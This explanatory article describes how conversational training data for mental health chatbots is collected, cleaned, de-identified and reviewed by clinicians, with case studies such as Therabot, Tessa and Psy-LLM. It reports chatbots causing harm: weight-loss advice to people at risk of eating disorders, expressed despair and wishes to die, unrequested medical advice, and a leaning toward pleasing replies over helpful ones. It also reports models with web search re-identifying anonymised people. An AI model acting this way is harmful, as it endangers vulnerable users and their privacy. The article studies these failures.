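# Curation and Expert Review of Training Data for Mental Health and Other Sensitive Chatbots

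## What does it mean to review a chatbot's training data?

Training data is the text a language model learns from. For a chatbot that discusses depression, eating disorders or other subjects where a bad answer can hurt someone, the most important part is usually a set of conversations and question-and-answer pairs that show what a good reply looks like. Reviewing this set means that people, often clinicians, go through the examples with the help of software and delete, correct or rate them before the model learns from them. Most published accounts of this kind of review come from mental health.

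How much protection review gives depends on where the reviewed text enters the model's training and how freely the finished chatbot can compose its own sentences.

### From general text to conversation

Developers begin by training a model on a very large body of general text, much of it from the internet, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. After each prediction, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The result is a base model, which is fluent but does not yet converse. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that a base model handles an instruction as text to complete. After the words "I can't sleep and I feel worthless", it might produce another line of the same diary entry or a forum reply of any quality, because both follow such sentences online.

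Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. The prediction task stays the same, but each record now pairs a message with a reply. An invented record for a support chatbot might contain the message "I've slept badly for weeks and I feel like a burden to everyone" and the reply "That sounds exhausting, and I'm glad you told me. Have you had any thoughts of ending your life?" Training raises the probability that the model will produce that reply, token by token, after that message. Developers usually score only the model's predictions of the reply. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) documents a small Turkish model whose training also counts the user's words, at a fifth of the weight. Reviewers therefore have most reason to worry about the replies, since training reinforces careless sentences there as much as careful ones.

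Many developers then add preference data, which records which of two or more replies a rater preferred. For the same invented message, a preference record would pair the reply above with an alternative such as "Everyone feels like that sometimes. Try to think positive!" and mark the question about suicidal thoughts as the preferred reply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use thousands of these comparisons to train a separate reward model that can score any reply, then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot using the pairs themselves.

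Each record in preference data only compares two replies. If both are poor, the rater's choice still pushes the model towards one of them. A reviewer has to ask whether the preferred reply was good, as well as whether the rater picked the better one.

General-purpose models need a lot of this material. *Instella* (2025), on a family of open models, reports fine-tuning on 2.3 million pairs of instructions and responses before preference training. *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026), on a model for European Portuguese, reports 478,000 preference pairs, some of them included to improve safety. Preference training is common but optional. The Turkish model's developers tried three variants of it, found that conversation quality fell, and released the version that had only been fine-tuned.

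A team building a mental health chatbot usually takes a model that another organisation has already trained and either fine-tunes it on a much smaller clinical dataset or steers it with written instructions alone. Clinicians can read the clinical dataset, but they have no practical way to read the general text the original model was trained on, which still shapes what the chatbot produces.

### Scripted and generative chatbots

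Staff wrote every line for older mental health chatbots, which followed a set of rules to choose a reply to each kind of input instead of learning their replies. Woebot Health, the company behind one of the best-known examples, said that in-house writers composed everything its chatbot said, clinicians reviewed it, and the conversation followed something like a very complex decision tree. A clinician who approves such a script has approved every sentence the chatbot can send.

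The approval does not cover when the chatbot will send each line. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reports on 2,409 people's use of Tessa, a scripted chatbot for women at risk of an eating disorder. One line praised users for recognising their "great qualities", and Tessa sent it to people who had just written that they hated themselves. Over six months, the team read 52,129 user comments, which took at most 60 hours, and rewrote the lines that had caused problems. Reviewing the script was never quite enough, even for a scripted chatbot, but the script had a finite number of lines, so staff could find and replace the faulty ones.

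A generative chatbot composes each reply one token at a time, according to probabilities learned in training. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token reply could take about 10^470 forms. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to review. Reviewed training examples make some replies more likely and others less likely, but they don't limit the chatbot to a fixed set of replies. A clinician can approve 5,000 training conversations as examples of good behaviour, but still has to hope that the model generalises from them correctly.

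According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass, the company that operated the chatbot Tessa, later added a question-and-answer feature that could generate new text. In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), which had been promoting Tessa, took it down after a user published the weight-loss advice she had received. Cass's chief executive said that NEDA's contract covered the upgrade, but NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told the association about it and that NEDA would have refused it. Either way, the clinicians' approval of the original script gave no assurance about sentences that the new feature might compose.

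Some designs combine language models with scripted replies. Woebot Health has used language models to sort a user's message into a category and then shown the user a passage written by a person, so no generated text reaches the user. Purely scripted systems are also still in use. In *Before and After ChatGPT*, a review of 146 studies, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) note that many deployed applications keep rule-based or other older methods because developers can predict and control them. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* evaluates a rule-based chatbot that the public was using in both countries.

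However, *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) describes a broad shift to generative systems and cites the 2025 closure of the Woebot app as a sign of it. For most new products, then, the text that reviewers check beforehand is no longer the text that users will read.

### Three places to catch a fault

Data-level review means inspecting the training examples themselves, before or apart from any test of the trained model. For Psy-LLM, a Chinese-language counselling system, academic experts assessed the cleaned datasets for accuracy, relevance and coherence. A dangerous reply is easiest to deal with at this stage, because removing it means deleting a record. But a reviewer sees only the messages in the dataset, and learns nothing directly about how the model will respond to other ones.

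Model-level testing means giving the trained model prompts, or having simulated users talk to it, and judging its output. This tests the combined effect of everything that shaped the model, including the general text that no clinician has read. However, testers can try only the situations they think of.

Monitoring in use means checking real conversations after a chatbot is released and acting on what reviewers find. It covers what people actually type, but by the time a reviewer sees a bad reply, a user has usually seen it too.

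A trial of an experimental generative version of Woebot shows how the last two differ in practice. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) first had testers play 42 invented personas and found no breach of their rules, such as bans on diagnosis and medical advice. After 81 people had been assigned the generative version for two weeks, two reviewers judged each of the 2,207 replies it had generated. The team again found no breach, but considered four replies undesirable, including one that associated a user's hangover with having a good time. The persona tests had not revealed these problems, and data-level review could not have done so either, because the replies came from a general model that the company had not fine-tuned.

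Golden and Aboujaoude compared seven frameworks for evaluating generative mental health tools and found that most concentrate on a single assessment at release. Two call for some evaluation after launch, but none sets out a system for tracking adverse events (harms that occur during treatment).

### What developers report doing

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest picture of current practice. It is a scoping review, which maps the research in a field without pooling the results into one estimate of effect. The team searched seven databases and search engines in July 2024 and again in July 2025, and two reviewers independently screened the records. Of 1,899 records, 21 studies from eleven countries qualified, each describing a generative chatbot built specifically for mental health.

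Fine-tuning on curated data was the most common technical safeguard, used by 12 of the 21 systems. Nine relied on written instructions to the model, some alongside fine-tuning. The clinical datasets were small compared with those used for general-purpose models. VCounselor, a Chinese counselling chatbot, used 80 annotated cases. TeaBot, built for students in Kyrgyzstan, used 240 examples of distorted thinking that psychology students had collected and a licensed psychologist had validated. Psy-LLM used far more data, with 56,000 question-and-answer pairs that psychologists had verified.

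The number of chatbots that learned how to reply from conversations checked by experts must be lower than twelve. That figure appears to include two systems whose developers relied partly on web-scraped or synthetic text, and developers did not always fine-tune the part that writes to the user. In the Woebot trial, as Campellone and colleagues explain, fine-tuning produced a filter that recognised off-topic messages. In CareBot, a Malaysian chatbot for stressed workers, a fine-tuned component detected emotions and GPT-3.5 wrote the replies. Several of the other chatbots, such as the depression-screening chatbot HopeBot, ran on a general model with instructions alone, so their developers had no training examples of their own to review.

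Clinicians and other specialists took part in most of the projects. They curated and validated training data, advised on ethical design, and judged sample responses before people used the system. For Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, a board-certified psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist curated the training conversations.

Human involvement drops sharply once people start using the chatbots. Most of the studies reported no human monitoring then, only two described a formal process for recording adverse events, and none defined what would count as one. Therabot was the main exception, because clinicians supervised every response during its trial. Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that anyone could sustain this at scale, and suggest using software to pick out risky conversations for people to read.

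A separate review, *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion about data. It examined 20 studies, of which 18 used fine-tuned or otherwise adapted models. Those studies rarely disclosed where the training data came from or how people had annotated it, and none systematically audited its model for safety with high-risk users. The two reviews are not fully independent because they share some systems, including Psy-LLM. Without disclosure about the data, an outsider often cannot check a developer's claim that a dataset is expert-curated.

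The scoping review's counts may not represent the field as a whole. It covers only peer-reviewed work in English, and few of its 21 systems are proprietary commercial products. Journals may not describe whether a company's product has safeguards. The counts also depend on what researchers reported, so a team that monitored conversations without mentioning it would be counted the same as a team that did not monitor them. The search ended in July 2025, and many of the systems ran on models such as GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2, which newer models have long since surpassed.

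The underlying studies are also unlikely to reveal rare harms. *A Scoping Review of Generative AI in Mental Health Support*, which covered 132 studies up to July 2025, found 36 that tested client-facing tools with human participants. The median study had 42 participants, and 35 of the 36 recruited people without a diagnosed mental disorder. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in a hundred, a study of 42 people would miss it about two times in three. The chance of missing it would be even higher in these studies because their samples mostly lacked the people most at risk.

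General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT are not among the 21 systems, although many people turn to them for support. Golden and Aboujaoude cite a nationally representative survey from late 2025 in which 19.2% of American adolescents and young adults said they had asked an AI chatbot for mental health advice.

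## Where do the conversations come from, and how much does the source matter?

A fine-tuned model imitates the replies in its training conversations, so it matters who gave those replies, whether they knew anything about therapy, and whether they were typing or talking. The source also determines whose private troubles the dataset contains and what those people agreed to.

The Dartmouth College team behind the chatbot Therabot tried three sources of conversations in turn and has spoken openly about the two that failed. Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist, began the project in 2019 with the psychiatrist Michael Heinz. Jacobson gives the fullest account in a *What's Your Problem?* podcast interview, *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025).

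### Peer-support forums

The team started with online forums where people discuss their mental health with each other. Hundreds of thousands of conversations were available, and research on cancer survivors had linked access to such forums with better mental health. Testers told a model trained on these conversations that they were feeling depressed and asked what to do. As Jacobson remembers it, the model replied that it felt depressed every day, could hardly get out of bed and wanted its life to be over.

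The model had learned the pattern from its data. On a forum, the person who answers a post about depression is often depressed too, and starts with their own story. That can comfort a reader, because the story is true and its author is still alive to tell it. A chatbot that writes the same words is telling a false story, and it responds to the user's despair by expressing more despair.

Forums are still a good record of how people describe distress when no clinician is present. They are therefore more useful as a source of user messages, such as realistic test questions, than as a source of replies.

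Consent is weak even when posts are public. People wrote them for other members, often under a pseudonym but with enough detail for an acquaintance to identify the writer. Once developers copy and combine such material, its origin can become hard to trace. *TheraGen* (2024) describes a chatbot trained on 100,000 Reddit posts and comments, 10,000 tweets and 700,000 "anonymized therapy session transcripts" from Kaggle and Hugging Face, two sites where anyone can upload a dataset. It is very unlikely that 700,000 real therapy sessions are publicly available to download. Many of these records may be single exchanges or text written by a model, and a reviewer cannot tell which from the label.

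### Counsellors who answer in writing

Some datasets come from websites where members of the public post questions and counsellors answer them. CounselChat, collected from such platforms, holds about 3,600 questions and answers, according to *MentalChat16K* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2025). PsyQA has about 22,000 questions and 56,000 answers from a Chinese mental health platform.

Counsellors wrote these answers to be read, which suits a chatbot because nothing depends on tone of voice or a nod. But the format allows only one exchange. A counsellor who can't ask a follow-up question has to cover several possibilities at once, often in a short essay. Training on these essays gives a model no examples of how to ask one question and wait, or of what to do ten messages later. The privacy problem is much the same as on forums, since people wrote in for a counsellor's advice and did not volunteer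 to train software.

ESConv avoids both problems because people created its conversations for the dataset, and everyone involved knew this. It contains more than 1,000 text chats in which one paid participant described a problem and another, briefed on a set of support strategies, tried to help. The helpers were not clinicians, though, so the chats are better examples of kind listening than of treatment. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a Chinese chatbot, Emohaa, whose developers translated and used a dataset of this type in which the supporters were trained.

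### Recorded and acted sessions

After the forum data failed, the Therabot team obtained thousands of videos made for teaching psychotherapists, some showing real patients who had consented to appear and others showing actors. The second model, trained on this material, answered the same opening question with "mm-hmm". If the tester continued, the model often attributed the problem to the user's mother or parents within about five turns. In a second interview, on the podcast Depresh Mode, Jacobson adds that nobody had mentioned the mother. Clinicians found about one in ten of the model's replies acceptable.

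Jacobson has given two explanations. In the first interview he blames the medium, since "mm-hmm" is a good response from a therapist who is leaning forward and nodding but a useless one on a screen. In his slides for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *An Academic Perspective on Developing & Regulating Generative AI for Mental Health*, he blames "the bad habits of psychotherapists", which the model had learned.

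We can't tell from Therabot's history whether the medium or the therapists' habits were at fault, but the difference matters to anyone choosing data. If it was the medium, transcripts of counselling by text message should work much better, because the words were all that the client received. If it was the therapists' habits, those transcripts might have the same problem. Xu and colleagues mention a research collection of text counselling with more than 13 million messages.

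Datasets from real sessions are mostly small. HOPE has 12,900 utterances from videos of counselling sessions, each labelled with its function in the conversation, such as asking for information. Its creators intended it to train software that recognises those functions, not software that replies. Psych8K, the training set for the model ChatPsychiatrist, comes from 260 recordings of real counselling. The developers of another chatbot, DrBot, used 7,000 lines of session transcripts.

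Unlike question-and-answer pages, therapy sessions show the course of a whole conversation, so a model can learn from them how a therapist returns to something the client said half an hour earlier. Sessions are also the most sensitive source. Even the patients in the teaching videos, who did consent, had presumably agreed to be watched by student therapists, not to have their sessions used to train a chatbot.

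### Dialogues written by experts

For the third version, the Therabot team wrote the conversations itself. Team members went chapter by chapter through treatment manuals that had been tested in randomised trials, mainly for cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which aims to change a person's habits of thought and behaviour, and picked the techniques that would work in a chat. Then they invented a patient with a problem and a personality and wrote both sides of the conversation, giving the therapist the replies they would want from Therabot. A second team member reviewed every dialogue before it went into the training data.

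The slides describe the writers as clinical experts, including psychiatrists and psychologists. In the podcast, Jacobson lists postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and undergraduates. Both descriptions can be true of a team of 100, but "expert-written" then covers a wide range of expertise.

According to Jacobson, about nine in ten replies were now what the clinicians wanted. The slides give slightly different figures, with a rise from under 15% to over 85%. The team spent the next two years trying to provoke harmful replies, for example by asking for help with losing weight, a dangerous request from someone with an eating disorder. Whenever the model failed, they wrote new training dialogues to correct it.

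This is the developers' own account, not a controlled comparison, which would train the same base model on equal amounts of each kind of data and have raters score the replies without knowing which model wrote them. The developers built the versions one after another over several years, while language models were improving quickly, and the project's own clinicians judged the results. The account is still good evidence that the source matters, because each failure resembles its source so closely. It is much weaker evidence of how much the new dialogues contributed to the rise to 90%.

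Press coverage has also obscured the fact that the team created new dialogues but used them to fine-tune an existing model. Valley News (2026) reports Heinz as saying that the team trained its own model "from scratch". The paper on Therabot's clinical trial, as quoted in The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, describes a model "fine-tuned on expert-curated mental health dialogues". Olisaeloka and colleagues identify the underlying models as Falcon-7B and LLaMA 2-70B, which other organisations had already trained on general text. The phrase "from scratch" probably comes from descriptions of the dataset, since Jacobson's slides include the line "We built our clinical data from scratch".

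Jacobson dates the 90% figure to about six months before the launch of ChatGPT, in the first half of 2022, and says the model was tiny by today's standards. Falcon and LLaMA 2 came out in 2023, so the figure belongs to an earlier model than the one patients used in the trial.

Written dialogues raise the fewest privacy problems because the patients are invented. Their main drawback is the labour of producing them. Jacobson estimates that the whole Therabot project took more than 100,000 hours. *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation* (2024) treats the effort of writing expert scripts as a barrier to wider use, and tests whether chatbots still need them. It compares a chatbot that follows fixed scripts, an unadapted language model, and two language models given the scripts through fine-tuning or instructions. It then tries an approach that requires less expert effort, in which experts specify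 strategies such as reflective listening and the model generates the wording.

The other drawback is that writers can only include the patients they think of. During the trial, some users described symptoms of sexually transmitted infections and asked how to treat them. The team had not expected this, and Therabot gave medical advice instead of sending the users to a doctor.

### Dialogues generated by a language model

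A developer who can't afford the writers can ask a large model to write both sides of the conversation. In *Fine-Tuning Open-Weight Language Models to Deliver Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (2024), a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters (adjustable weights) wrote CBT transcripts, and the researchers fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on them. They tested the results with another model, DeepSeek-V2.5, acting as the patient, so no depressed person took part in either the training or the test conversations.

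Generated dialogues are cheap, fluent and easy to steer. A developer can generate 500 conversations about grief in an afternoon without exposing anyone's session. But invented clients tend to explain themselves clearly and accept good advice, which real clients often don't do. A smaller model trained on these dialogues also copies the habits of the larger model that wrote them, including any tendency to flatter. Synthetic CBT sessions have also usually been shorter than real ones. DiaCBT, a newer synthetic corpus, addresses this by giving each client several sessions and basing the client on a diagram of their core beliefs and usual reactions, like those CBT therapists draw up.

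Xu and colleagues' dataset, MentalChat16K, allows a more direct comparison because half of it is generated and half is based on real sessions. The real half started with 378 transcripts from a clinical trial of problem-solving therapy for people caring for a relative or friend in hospice or palliative care. Behavioural health coaches ran the sessions in person or by video, and people transcribed the recordings.

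Because the team could not send patient data to a commercial service, they ran a small open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, on their own machines to tidy up the transcripts. The model condensed each page of transcript into a single exchange between caregiver and coach. After the team dropped the very short exchanges, 6,338 remained.

For the synthetic half, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote questions from imaginary clients and then answered them. The team specified 33 topics, in the proportions found on CounselChat, and obtained 9,775 question-and-answer pairs.

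According to the paper, people inspected the paraphrased transcripts to remove names, addresses, financial information and other identifying details. The paper's diagram calls this step human expert inspection and filtering, which could be mistaken for clinical review. Removing identifying details protects the caregivers, but it doesn't involve judging whether the coach's replies were good or whether Mistral summarised them faithfully. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the paraphrasing may have introduced errors. The caregivers signed a consent form covering the study's risks and benefits, and the research group that held the transcripts agreed to release them once the identifying details were removed.

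The team then fine-tuned three versions of each of seven open models, one on the interviews, one on the synthetic pairs, and one on both. The 21 resulting models and the seven originals answered 200 questions from Reddit and a mental health forum. Two language models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro, scored the answers from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including empathy and safety. A postdoctoral researcher and three master's students, with backgrounds in computer science and medical science, ranked the answers to 50 of the questions.

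Fine-tuning usually helped. The human raters ranked 19 of the 21 fine-tuned models above the originals. But the judges disagreed about which data was best. GPT-4 gave its top score to the synthetic version in 48 of 49 comparisons (seven models on seven qualities), while Gemini preferred the interview version in 42. The human raters put the synthetic version first for five of the seven models and the combined version first for the other two. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 favoured text resembling the output of GPT-3.5, a closely related model.

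Some of the improvement also has little to do with counselling. LLaMA 2's safety score from GPT-4 rose from 2.49 to 7.53 after training on the synthetic pairs, but this was the base version, which had never learned to hold a conversation. Almost any set of polite replies would have helped it. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions, is the more telling case:

| Added training data | Safety score from GPT-4 | Safety score from Gemini | Average human rank (1 is best, 7 is worst) |
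|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.84 | 7.86 | 3.20 |
| Interviews | 7.05 | 7.90 | 2.55 |
| Synthetic | 7.87 | 7.75 | 2.35 |
| Both | 7.38 | 7.89 | 3.10 |

The safety scores barely changed, except that GPT-4 scored the interview version 0.79 points lower. Human raters liked each kind of data by itself but saw little benefit in combining them. Mistral had also written the paraphrases in the interview data, so it was trained partly on its own output. This is a problem for the whole comparison, because the coaches' words passed through a language model before reaching the training set. The result is closer to a test of Mistral's summaries against GPT-3.5's synthetic data than a test of real data against synthetic data.

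Xu and colleagues advise against using models like these in practice for now. Their interview data also represents a narrow group. Of the 421 caregivers who answered a survey about their background, 415 were women, most of them white.

### Real sessions at telehealth companies

Companies that provide therapy online have far more material than any of these research teams, and by 2026 some were building their own chatbots. SonderMind, which connects clients with therapists, launched its companion, Sonder, in December 2025 on a general model with detailed instructions and safety filters. By August 2026 it had concluded that these only constrain a model "at the edges", and that no instructions reliably stop a model from choosing the reply that feels good over the one that helps (SonderMind, 2026). These limits are a reason a company might want to fine-tune. Fine-tuning requires examples, and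 a therapy company's own records are an obvious source.

Talkspace's chatbot, Tee, appeared in June 2026. *Millions turn to AI chatbots for mental health advice*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that the company built Tee on about 450 million pieces of therapy-related data, including diagnoses, treatment goals and appointment notes, and that clinicians trained and tested the model. Talkspace's chief executive, Jon Cohen, told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that Tee is "not a clinician" and that people need a safe alternative to general chatbots.

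"Built on" could mean that the company fine-tuned a model on the records, let the chatbot look things up in them, or used them to design tests. Notes also differ from conversations because they record what a therapist thought worth writing down afterwards. A model could learn from them which treatment goals usually go with which diagnosis, but not how to discuss either with a frightened person.

Other companies say even less. Slingshot says its chatbot, Ash, was trained on "proprietary expert data" (quoted in ClearHealthCosts, 2026), which could mean recorded sessions, written dialogues or clinicians' ratings. Some companies process sessions but give no sign that they train on them. Grow Therapy (2026) says its software had produced more than a million summaries of therapy sessions by May 2026. A client might well accept a summary that serves their own treatment but refuse to let the session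 be used to train a product for other people.

American law does not always let clients choose whether their records are used for training. The main federal health privacy rule, issued under HIPAA, stops applying to records once a company has removed identifying details to a set standard. The rule then doesn't require the company to ask anyone before training on them, although state law or the company's own promises may.

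The Therabot team holds itself to a stricter standard. Heinz told Valley News that it has never trained on conversations from its studies, because that would require consent from every participant. "It's not enough to just remove names," he said, since someone could probably still work out who the people were. Therapy sessions are full of details that could identify a client, such as a sister's wedding or a row with a head teacher. These details are often what the session was about, so removing them to protect the client also makes the conversation less useful for training.

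## How is a conversational dataset cleaned?

Cleaning turns collected text into records that a model can learn from. Software does most of the cleaning, usually before a clinician sees the data. It repairs formatting, deletes duplicates and junk, and removes details that could identify people. Developers first wrote many of the cleaning rules for ordinary web pages, and some of those rules delete text that is important in a conversation about distress.

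Lai, Shi and colleagues (2023) list each of their cleaning rules in *Psy-LLM*, so their Chinese counselling system is a useful historical example. Its models were tiny by today's standards, but developers still use most of the same steps. The team ran crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically, on eight computers for about 70 hours. They collected 2 GB of text from the discussion forum Tianya, 500 MB from the question-and-answer site Zhihu and 200 MB from Yixinli, a mental health platform. With some transcribed audio and video, this came to about 400,000 samples. The team also used PsyQA, the set of 56,000 counselling answers described earlier, which its creators had already cleaned.

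### Repairing the format

A crawler saves pages, but fine-tuning needs messages paired with replies, so developers have to strip out menus, decide where each record starts and ends, and label who is speaking. Lai and colleagues converted conversations into questions and answers and separated the samples with blank lines. With this format, blank lines inside a sample have to be removed, or the software would split a post with several paragraphs into several records, most of them without a reply.

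Wrong speaker labels do more damage, because they train the chatbot to talk like the client. In *MOCC-R1*, Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) built the MOCC dataset from videos of counselling sessions. Software transcribed the speech and identified the speakers from both sound and picture, and people checked the lines where the two disagreed. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour*, Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) cleaned four counselling datasets to build a test for chatbots. Seven transcripts had misplaced lines, and the team put them back in order by hand.

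### Removing duplicates

The same text often appears many times in crawled data, because users repost it and websites copy each other. A model that sees one reply fifty times learns it too strongly and may repeat it word for word. Exact copies are easy to find. For near-copies, developers need a measure of how similar two texts are, and the usual choice is Jaccard similarity. It treats each text as a set and divides the number of elements the two sets share by the number that appear in either:

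J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one person writes "I feel safe tonight" and another writes "I don't feel safe tonight", the two messages share four of their five distinct words, so their similarity is 0.8. A filter that removes anything above 0.7 would keep only one of them, although they mean opposite things.

Comparing short runs of words reduces this risk. The first message contains "I feel", "feel safe" and "safe tonight". The second contains "I don't", "don't feel", "feel safe" and "safe tonight". The messages share two of the five distinct runs, so the similarity falls to 0.4. In a long post, though, one extra "don't" barely changes the score with either method.

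Comparing every record with every other one is slow, since 68,000 records make about 2.3 billion pairs. A technique called MinHash speeds this up. The software gives each word or run of words a random-looking number, using the same rule for every text, and keeps only the smallest number from each text. The probability that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. If the software repeats this with 100 different rules and 70 of the smallest numbers match, the similarity is about 0.7. The software then groups texts using their lists of smallest numbers, so that it only compares texts that are likely to match.

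Wei, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *MoPHES*, used this method on Chinese counselling data and reported how much it removed, which few teams do. They started with 113,552 question-and-answer pairs. Minimum lengths and an AI filter for poor or irrelevant replies reduced these to about 68,000. They then removed about 33,000 near-duplicates, almost half of what was left, using a threshold of 70%.

The result also depends on which text the software compares. Many questions in PsyQA have several answers. If the software compares only the questions, it will delete all but one of the answers to each question as duplicates, even if each gives different advice.

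### Spam, length and punctuation rules

An invented exchange shows what Psy-LLM's seven rules do. At 03:12, forum user @nightowl writes, "I can't do this any more!!! Is anyone awake???" At 03:15, @sam_k replies, "I'm awake. Are you safe right now? This helpline is open:" and adds a link. Including the names and times, the exchange has 133 characters before the link.

| Rule, in the order listed | Effect on the exchange |
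|---|---|
| Delete duplicate samples | None, unless someone has reposted it |
| Delete samples with advertising keywords | None here, but "free, call now" might have matched the list |
| Delete samples under 150 characters | None, because the link takes it past 150 |
| Remove web addresses | The link disappears |
| Remove user names and posting times | Both names and both times disappear |
| Remove repeated punctuation | "!!!" and "???" probably shrink to one mark each |
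| Convert traditional Chinese characters to simplified ones | None, because the example is in English |

The reply now ends with "This helpline is open:" and nothing after it, so a model trained on this record learns to announce a helpline without naming one. The record no longer shows that @nightowl was writing in the middle of the night, or that someone answered within three minutes. The single exclamation mark also makes the message look calmer. These effects come from applying the rules to a made-up example. Lai and colleagues did not study them, and one cannot tell from their paper how often they occurred in the real data.

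Psy-LLM further processed the data for WenZhong, one of its two models, by removing all punctuation. In English, this would make "You're safe?" and "You're safe." identical. Chinese would lose less because it often also marks a question with a word. But a model trained only on unpunctuated text has no examples of how to punctuate a reply.

The invented exchange passed the length check only because the check came before the removal of links. Without its link, it has 100 characters, which is too few to pass. A Chinese version would probably have failed even with the link, because Chinese needs far fewer characters to say the same thing.

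The 150-character minimum comes from *PanGu-α*, in which Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) applied it to general web pages while building the model family behind Psy-LLM. It suits web pages because a very short page is often just a title or a menu. *ChineseWebText 2.0* (2024), another general collection, sets its minimum at 200. But a person in crisis may type only five words. Psy-LLM's rule measures the whole sample, so a short message is kept if the reply is long enough. Wei and colleagues also require at least 50 characters in the user's message alone, which excludes a short cry for help however good the reply is.

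Badawi and colleagues kept messages as short as four words. They classed 173 of their 936 questions from the counselling website CounselChat as having little or no context. Their example is "I'm very depressed. How do I find someone to talk to?" A chatbot will receive many messages like this, so a dataset without them omits an important part of what the chatbot has to handle.

Filters for harmful content can cause a similar problem. A filter that treats every mention of self-harm as unsafe will delete the conversations in which a counsellor responds to self-harm well. Zeng and colleagues deleted web pages that contained more than three words from a list of 724 sensitive words, although this filter is not among Psy-LLM's seven listed rules. *EFT-CoT* (2026) describes 67,778 newer question-and-answer pairs from Yixinli, filtered with the safety mechanisms built into general-purpose models.

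### Did the cleaning help?

Lai and colleagues collected 400,000 samples but give length statistics for 371,434, about 7% fewer. These samples averaged 5,343 characters, with a median of 1,835. The longest had 454,611 characters, about the length of a novel, so at least some of the text did not resemble a chat at all.

The shortest sample was empty, despite the 150-character minimum. According to the paper, cleaning left some samples empty, and the team then removed them. The most likely cause is the order of the rules, because a sample made up only of links could pass the length check and then lose all its text when the links were removed.

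The paper doesn't report how many samples each rule removed, so readers can't tell how many pleas for help the length rule deleted or whether most of the missing 7% was advertising.

The team calculated perplexity with the smallest PanGu model after each cleaning stage to judge whether the cleaning had helped. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and the team took a lower score as a sign of better data. Their description of the procedure includes no scores.

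Zeng and colleagues had used perplexity differently, training a model on a sample of the cleaned text and then measuring its perplexity on a separate set of high-quality text. This tests whether a model learns something useful from the cleaned data. Lai and colleagues don't specify which text they scored. If it was the cleaned data itself, the score would fall whenever a rule removed unusual text, whether that was spam or a frantic message full of typing errors.

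### Removing identifying details

Psy-LLM's rule of removing user names and posting times is a basic form of de-identification, the removal of details that could reveal who someone is. It gives little protection to people whose words came from a public forum, because anyone can paste a sentence into a search engine and find the user name while the original post is still online.

Zheng and colleagues cleaned MOCC more carefully. Software marked names, contact details and other sensitive passages in the transcripts. The team then replaced each one with a vaguer phrase or a typed placeholder, a label such as PERSON or CITY that shows what kind of detail was there. People checked the replacements by hand, and a clinical psychologist and two trained graduates reviewed the results. The placeholder in "PERSON took my car keys" preserves the sense of the sentence, which would be hard to follow if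 the name were deleted. But a chatbot trained on many placeholders may start using them with real users.

Besides the transcripts, MOCC contains frames from the videos, which came from YouTube and a subscription library, so a viewer may recognise someone whose name the team removed.

*CompanionBench* (2026), a test built from real conversations with AI companions, replaces dates with phrases such as "three days ago". This hides the date but keeps the order of events, which Psy-LLM's rule removes. *CompanionBench* also considers details that identify someone only when combined. For example, very few women are midwives with twins who lost a husband in a climbing accident.

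*Anonpsy* (Lim and Kim, 2026) tested whether rewriting can hide such combinations. A language model rewrote published psychiatric teaching cases, with instructions to change places, relationships and distinctive events. Five psychiatrists compared ten of the rewritten cases with the originals and rated the risk of identification from 1 to 5, where 3 meant that someone who knew the patient could plausibly recognise them. The rewrites averaged 2.8.

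Lim and Kim's own method first maps the symptoms, treatments and order of events, then invents new circumstances around them. It averaged 1.5, and the psychiatrists could still work out the diagnosis about equally well. The raters had just read the originals, which made recognition easier than it would be in practice. But a rare illness could still identify a patient, and rewriting can't hide the illness without changing the case.

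A stranger can now search for a person's identity much faster than before. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews about work, each based on a real person who had revealed their identity on Reddit and linked to a public web page. They left out people's names, then asked AI models, most of them with web search, to identify the speakers. The best models named the right person in about 48% of cases.

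Wen and Li next took 143 interviews in which at least one model had already identified the speaker and ran a standard tool that masks names and similar details. At least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of them. The tool had changed only 0.42% of the characters, because most of the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a description of someone's job combined with a project and a length of time. Replacing true details with false ones worked better, cutting the models' average success from 75% to 34%, but doing this to a therapy dataset would mean training the chatbot on facts the client never gave.

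These rates would probably be much lower for therapy clients, because Wen and Li chose people with public information online. They also examined 1,250 real interviews that the AI company Anthropic had anonymised and published, and found likely matches for 43 people, or 3.4%. They had no list of true names to check the matches against.

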